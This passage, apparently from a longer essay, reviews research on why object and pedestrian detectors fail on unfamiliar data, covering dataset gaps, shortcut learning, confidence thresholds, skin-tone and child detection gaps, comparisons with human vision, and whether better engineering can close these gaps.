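When a detector is tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on, some of the loss in accuracy may come from the labels. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) points out that two datasets can differ both in their scenes and in how they define their categories. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) notes that BDD100K often includes a person's umbrella or suitcase in the box, while COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, generally doesn't. On BDD100K, a detector trained on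 COCO beat one trained on BDD100K by 56.9 to 45.4 when a box needed an IoU of 0.5 to count, but lost by 16.0 to 18.8 when it needed 0.75. The COCO detector evidently found more of the people but drew boxes that fitted BDD100K's labels less well.

### Gaps in the training pictures

The simplest explanation for brittleness is that the training images omit too many of the cases a system will encounter. Even a large dataset can have such gaps. The Caltech pedestrian dataset has 14 times as many images as CityPersons, but only 1,273 different people, compared with 19,238 in CityPersons. Caltech's images are video frames, so the same person appears repeatedly against nearly the same background.

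Traffic cameras show the same effect with vehicles. *BMD-45* (2026) describes an existing dataset with 1.21 million bounding boxes but only about 8,200 different vehicles. A detector trained on that dataset had a mean average precision of 0.336 on the paper's new dataset, compared with 0.838 when trained on the new dataset itself. In thermal images, *Descriptor* (2026) found that models trained on LLVIP did poorly on the other datasets tested, although LLVIP is far larger than most of them.

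Training on more varied pictures can make a detector much less brittle. On the Caltech dataset's pictures of Los Angeles, Cascade R-CNN had a miss rate of 6.2% after training on that dataset, but 3.4% after training only on CrowdHuman's pictures from the internet. Hasan and colleagues lowered this to 2.5%, still without training on any Caltech pictures, by using a mixture of surveillance and street pictures first and then EuroCity Persons, a large European driving dataset.

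Rarity doesn't explain every gap in detection rates. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians from EuroCity Persons and sorted the people by posture. The detectors missed people with straight elbows more often than people with bent ones, although 75% of the pedestrians had straight elbows. They also did worse with side views, although these were slightly more common than back views, and with legs held straight and close together. These differences persisted among larger figures. A person standing straight and seen from the side has a narrow outline with few distinctive features, which may make detection harder even when the training pictures contain plenty of such people.

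### Learning the wrong cue

A network can also learn a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training pictures but fails elsewhere. Suppose 980 of 1,000 people in the training pictures are upright. A detector that relies on upright shapes can find 98% of them, so training does little to make it learn other cues. If the test pictures come from the same source, it finds about 98% of the people there too, so the benchmark doesn't reveal the shortcut. But it could miss nearly everyone who somersaults, which is how two Marines moved in the Squad X test.

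The classic evidence that image networks rely on texture comes from *ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Biased towards Texture* (Geirhos and colleagues, 2018), which used pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time, while ResNet-50, a widely used image network, chose it 22% of the time. After the network was retrained on photographs repainted in the styles of many paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, it chose the shape 81% of the time. Training on both repainted and ordinary photographs also raised the score of a Faster R-CNN detector built on the network from 70.7 to 75.1 on everyday photographs.

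The network could therefore use shape, but its original training had not required it to. Detectors' dependence on familiar backgrounds also fits this explanation. It is harder to show that a shortcut caused a particular failure. An experimenter has to change only the suspected cue, as Geirhos and colleagues did. Nobody has published such a test for the somersaulting Marines or the reflective strips.

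### Features that mean nothing to people

Some cues may predict the label reliably and still be invisible or meaningless to people. Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested this idea with small pictures from ten categories:

1. Take a picture, such as a dog, and choose another category at random, such as cat.
2. Change the pixels slightly, so that a trained network classifies the picture as a cat but a person still recognises a dog.
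3. Label the picture "cat", and do the same with the whole training set.
4. Train a new network on these pictures, and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

To a person, almost all the labels in the new training set look wrong. But the network trained on it classified 63% of the ordinary pictures correctly, when guessing would give 10%. The faint changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats.

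This helps explain why an adversarial pattern can transfer to a model it was not designed for, since two networks trained on similar pictures can learn the same features. It doesn't account for every attack. In *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Preetum Nakkiran constructed changes that fooled one network but did not transfer to others and were of no use in training a new one. The printed shirts that rarely worked on a second detector may have exploited quirks of the first.

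The theory is also less useful for explaining accidental failures. Nobody designed the strips on the IIHS mannequin to fool a car. Faint pixel changes of the kind Ilyas and colleagues used would mostly disappear in printing, which weakens even much bolder patterns. However, a feature people don't notice could depend on the camera or the image compression, and so work in one dataset and fail in the next.

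### Parts that make incompatible assumptions

A tracking system can also fail even when each part works as designed. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) treats two heavily overlapping boxes as the same person, which is wrong when people hug. In the Tempe crash, the path-prediction software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever the system changed her label, which it did often.

The confidence threshold is a more common example. Khoshkdahan and colleagues counted misses at different thresholds:

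| Detector | Missed, any confidence | Missed, threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.2% | 8.1% |
| ALFNet | 7.2% | 43.9% |
| CSP | 12.6% | 35.8% |
| MGAN | 15.1% | 44.4% |

ALFNet had produced a well-placed box for most of the people it missed at a score threshold of 0.5, but the box scored below the threshold. Some of these boxes may have been lucky guesses, since a detector with no threshold produces many false boxes. Still, a threshold chosen for one detector or city can discard many usable detections in another. A different threshold, or a tracker that uses low-scoring boxes, might fix this, but more training pictures would not necessarily help.

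### Larger models and broader training

Large pre-trained models have narrowed the gap in performance between ordinary photographs and many kinds of unusual picture. COCO-O, a 2023 test set, contains sketches, cartoons, paintings and bad weather, with objects from the same categories as COCO's ordinary photographs. A Faster R-CNN detector's score falls by more than half from COCO to COCO-O. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a much larger network that learned from a huge collection of unlabelled pictures. The researchers left this network unchanged and used COCO to train only a small detector on top of it. The combined system scored 65.6 on COCO and 66.4 on COCO-O, and its lead over rival systems was larger on COCO-O.

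Vision-language detectors have made similar progress. For example, Grounding DINO has a large lead on camouflaged animals. But *LAB-Det* (2026) notes that such models were trained mainly on general pictures and are less effective in specialised settings, such as underwater or industrial ones. This fits the idea that broad training helps by making fewer things unfamiliar. Cartoons, for example, are common on the internet but unusual for a detector trained on street scenes.

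A surveillance camera or drone may not be able to run such a large model, and small detectors don't always improve with each version, as the YOLO scores on camouflaged animals showed. It is also unclear how well open-vocabulary detectors resist adversarial clothing.

### Who is missed more often

Two versions of the same paper report very different effects of skin tone on pedestrian detection. Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, tested eight detectors on four sets of driving pictures. The first version reported that the detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians 7.52 percentage points more often than light-skinned ones. King's College London publicised the study that August in *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023). The current version, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, reports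 a difference of 0.44 points, which is not statistically significant.

Two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, produced nearly all of the original difference. Each missed 39% of dark-skinned people, compared with 8% and 11% of light-skinned people. The average difference for the other six detectors was about 0.2 points. The current version no longer shows the large gaps. In its dry-weather results, for example, YOLOX missed 4.2% of light-skinned people and 3.5% of dark-skinned people. The 7.52 figure should therefore no longer be used.

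Wilson and colleagues, who had collected the skin-tone labels that Li and colleagues used, had found a different gap. They tested eight COCO-trained detectors on a separate part of BDD100K. The detectors found lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people about equally well but placed their boxes less precisely around darker-skinned people. When a box needed the usual IoU of 0.5 to count, average precision was 92.0 for lighter-skinned people and 91.4 for darker-skinned people. At 0.75, the scores were 67.1 and 55.9, and removing partly hidden people from the test did not close that gap.

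This test included only 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people. Wilson and colleagues calculated that confirming a true difference of 5 points would take about 12,000 and 4,000 people, respectively. Georgia Tech also reported that the team could not test the models car companies use, because those models are not public.

Studies disagree about whether darkness widens the gap in detection between lighter- and darker-skinned people. The first version of the paper by Li and colleagues reported that it did, but that result again came from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet. Without them, the other detectors missed dark-skinned people about 2 percentage points less often than light-skinned people at night. Wilson and colleagues also got better results for darker-skinned people at night, but their night data included only 15 such people. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) found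 an advantage for lighter skin in good light and roughly equal results in dim light. Khoshkdahan and colleagues, however, cite earlier work that found 2.8% lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light.

The evidence about children is much more consistent. In the current version of their paper, Li and colleagues report that detectors missed about 44% of children and 24% of adults, a difference of 20.14 percentage points. All eight detectors did worse with children. The difference remained when the researchers randomly removed up to 80% of the adults to make the groups closer in size. Children are shorter, so they cover fewer pixels, and the pedestrians the detectors missed tended to have small bounding boxes. Comparing children and adults of equal height in pixels would show whether size explains the whole difference.

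The four detectors designed for pedestrians missed far more people at night than by day. Their miss rate rose from about 30% to 63% for adults and from 49% to 80% for children. These figures come from the paper's first version, but the four models' overall miss rates for children are the same in both versions. The night pictures contain only about 70 children and mostly come from a different dataset, so lighting may not be the only cause of the increase. Faster R-CNN, a general detector, missed 6% of adults by day and 10% at night.

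Differences between images can create or hide a difference in detection accuracy between groups. *ICON2* (Sudhakar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) compared detection across New York neighbourhoods. A detector was better at finding pedestrians in low-income areas than in high-income ones (average precision of 38.6 against 29.7), but worse at finding cars (48.7 against 53.2). A general bias towards rich neighbourhoods can't explain both results, so the researchers recommend comparing groups at the same object size, crowding and lighting.

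Clothing can also put a group at a disadvantage after detection. *A Culturally-Aware Benchmark for Person Re-Identification in Modest Attire* (2024) found that re-identification models lose accuracy whenever they are applied to a new dataset, and lose the most on one showing people in modest attire. If many people in a place wear similar loose garments, models that rely on clothing and body shape have fewer cues for telling them apart.

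### People and machines on the same pictures

People used to be clearly better than machines at recognizing objects in distorted photographs, but the best models have caught up. Geirhos and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Success in Closing the Gap between Human and Machine Vision*, tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures, including blurred, noisy and low-contrast ones. The best models, which had trained on very large datasets, matched or beat people on most of the sets. However, people and models still tended to make mistakes on different pictures. An operator who checks a camera's output may therefore catch some of its errors but will find them hard to predict.

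The people in that study saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, and viewing time matters when an object is in an unusual position. In *A Comparison between Humans and AI at Recognizing Objects in Unusual Poses*, Ollikka and colleagues (2024) showed people and models objects turned to odd angles. People with unlimited time did very well, while most of the models, with the exception of Google's Gemini, did much worse than on upright objects. When viewing time was shortened, people's accuracy fell to about the level of the models other than Gemini. A person may therefore need some extra thought to recognise a somersaulting Marine, and a fast detector has no time for that extra processing.

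People also fail in ways that detectors don't. In *Gorillas in Our Midst* (1999), Simons and Chabris asked viewers to count basketball passes in a video while someone in a gorilla suit, or a woman with an umbrella, walked through the game. Of 192 viewers, 46% did not notice. Training doesn't remove this weakness. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe inserted a picture of a gorilla into lung scans, and 20 of 24 radiologists missed it while searching for nodules. A detector processes every part of every frame, so it could find an intruder whom a busy guard overlooks.

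Camouflage limits both people and detectors, but people still do better on ordinary street scenes. Hasan and colleagues report a human miss rate of 0.88% on the Los Angeles pictures, about a third of the 2.5% their best detector achieved without training on them.

### Can better engineering close the gap?

One view is that all of these failures are engineering gaps that more varied data and better testing will close. The Los Angeles results are good evidence for this, since varied training cut the miss rate from 6.2% to 2.5% even though the detector no longer had the advantage of training on local footage. The Forester's near-perfect record in the IIHS test and DINOv3's performance on COCO-O also support this view. Better training can also help a disadvantaged group without harming others. When Wilson and colleagues tripled the weight of errors on darker-skinned people during training, average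 precision at an IoU of 0.75 rose from 53.5 to 58.3 for darker-skinned people and from 59.8 to 63.4 for lighter-skinned people.

Other results from the same studies are less encouraging. On EuroCity Persons, Cascade R-CNN had a miss rate of 6.9% when trained on that dataset, but 16% to 18% when trained on either of the two large, varied collections. Artificial images did little to help a detector in a new place. When Bhowmick and colleagues replaced half of the KITTI training frames with artificial ones, the score on BDD100K rose only from 11.1 to 18.4, and the score on KITTI fell from 88.0 to 45.1. Their artificial pedestrians differed mainly in their faces, so more varied ones might do better. With lidar, adding artificial scenes to the KITTI training data lowered the score slightly.

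Collecting examples of rare cases also takes a lot of data. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of unusual encounter, such as a person under a box or behind a fir tree, and each kind occurs once in 10 million encounters. Together they make up one encounter in a thousand, so a large fleet of cars would meet them every day. A training set of 1 million random encounters would include only about 10% of the kinds, while 10 million would include about 63% and 100 million nearly all of them. Companies with many cameras could collect that much, but they would still miss most kinds that are a hundred times rarer. A detector that learns what makes a body recognisable in any position wouldn't need an example of each kind.

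The engineering view is weakest when people are trying to fool the system. Unlike ordinary pedestrians, attackers can change their clothes in response to an improved detector. Adversarial training stopped one set of printed clothes almost completely, but clothes designed to beat that defence succeeded more than half the time. Collecting more street pictures can't solve this problem, because attackers can design new clothes after the training has ended.
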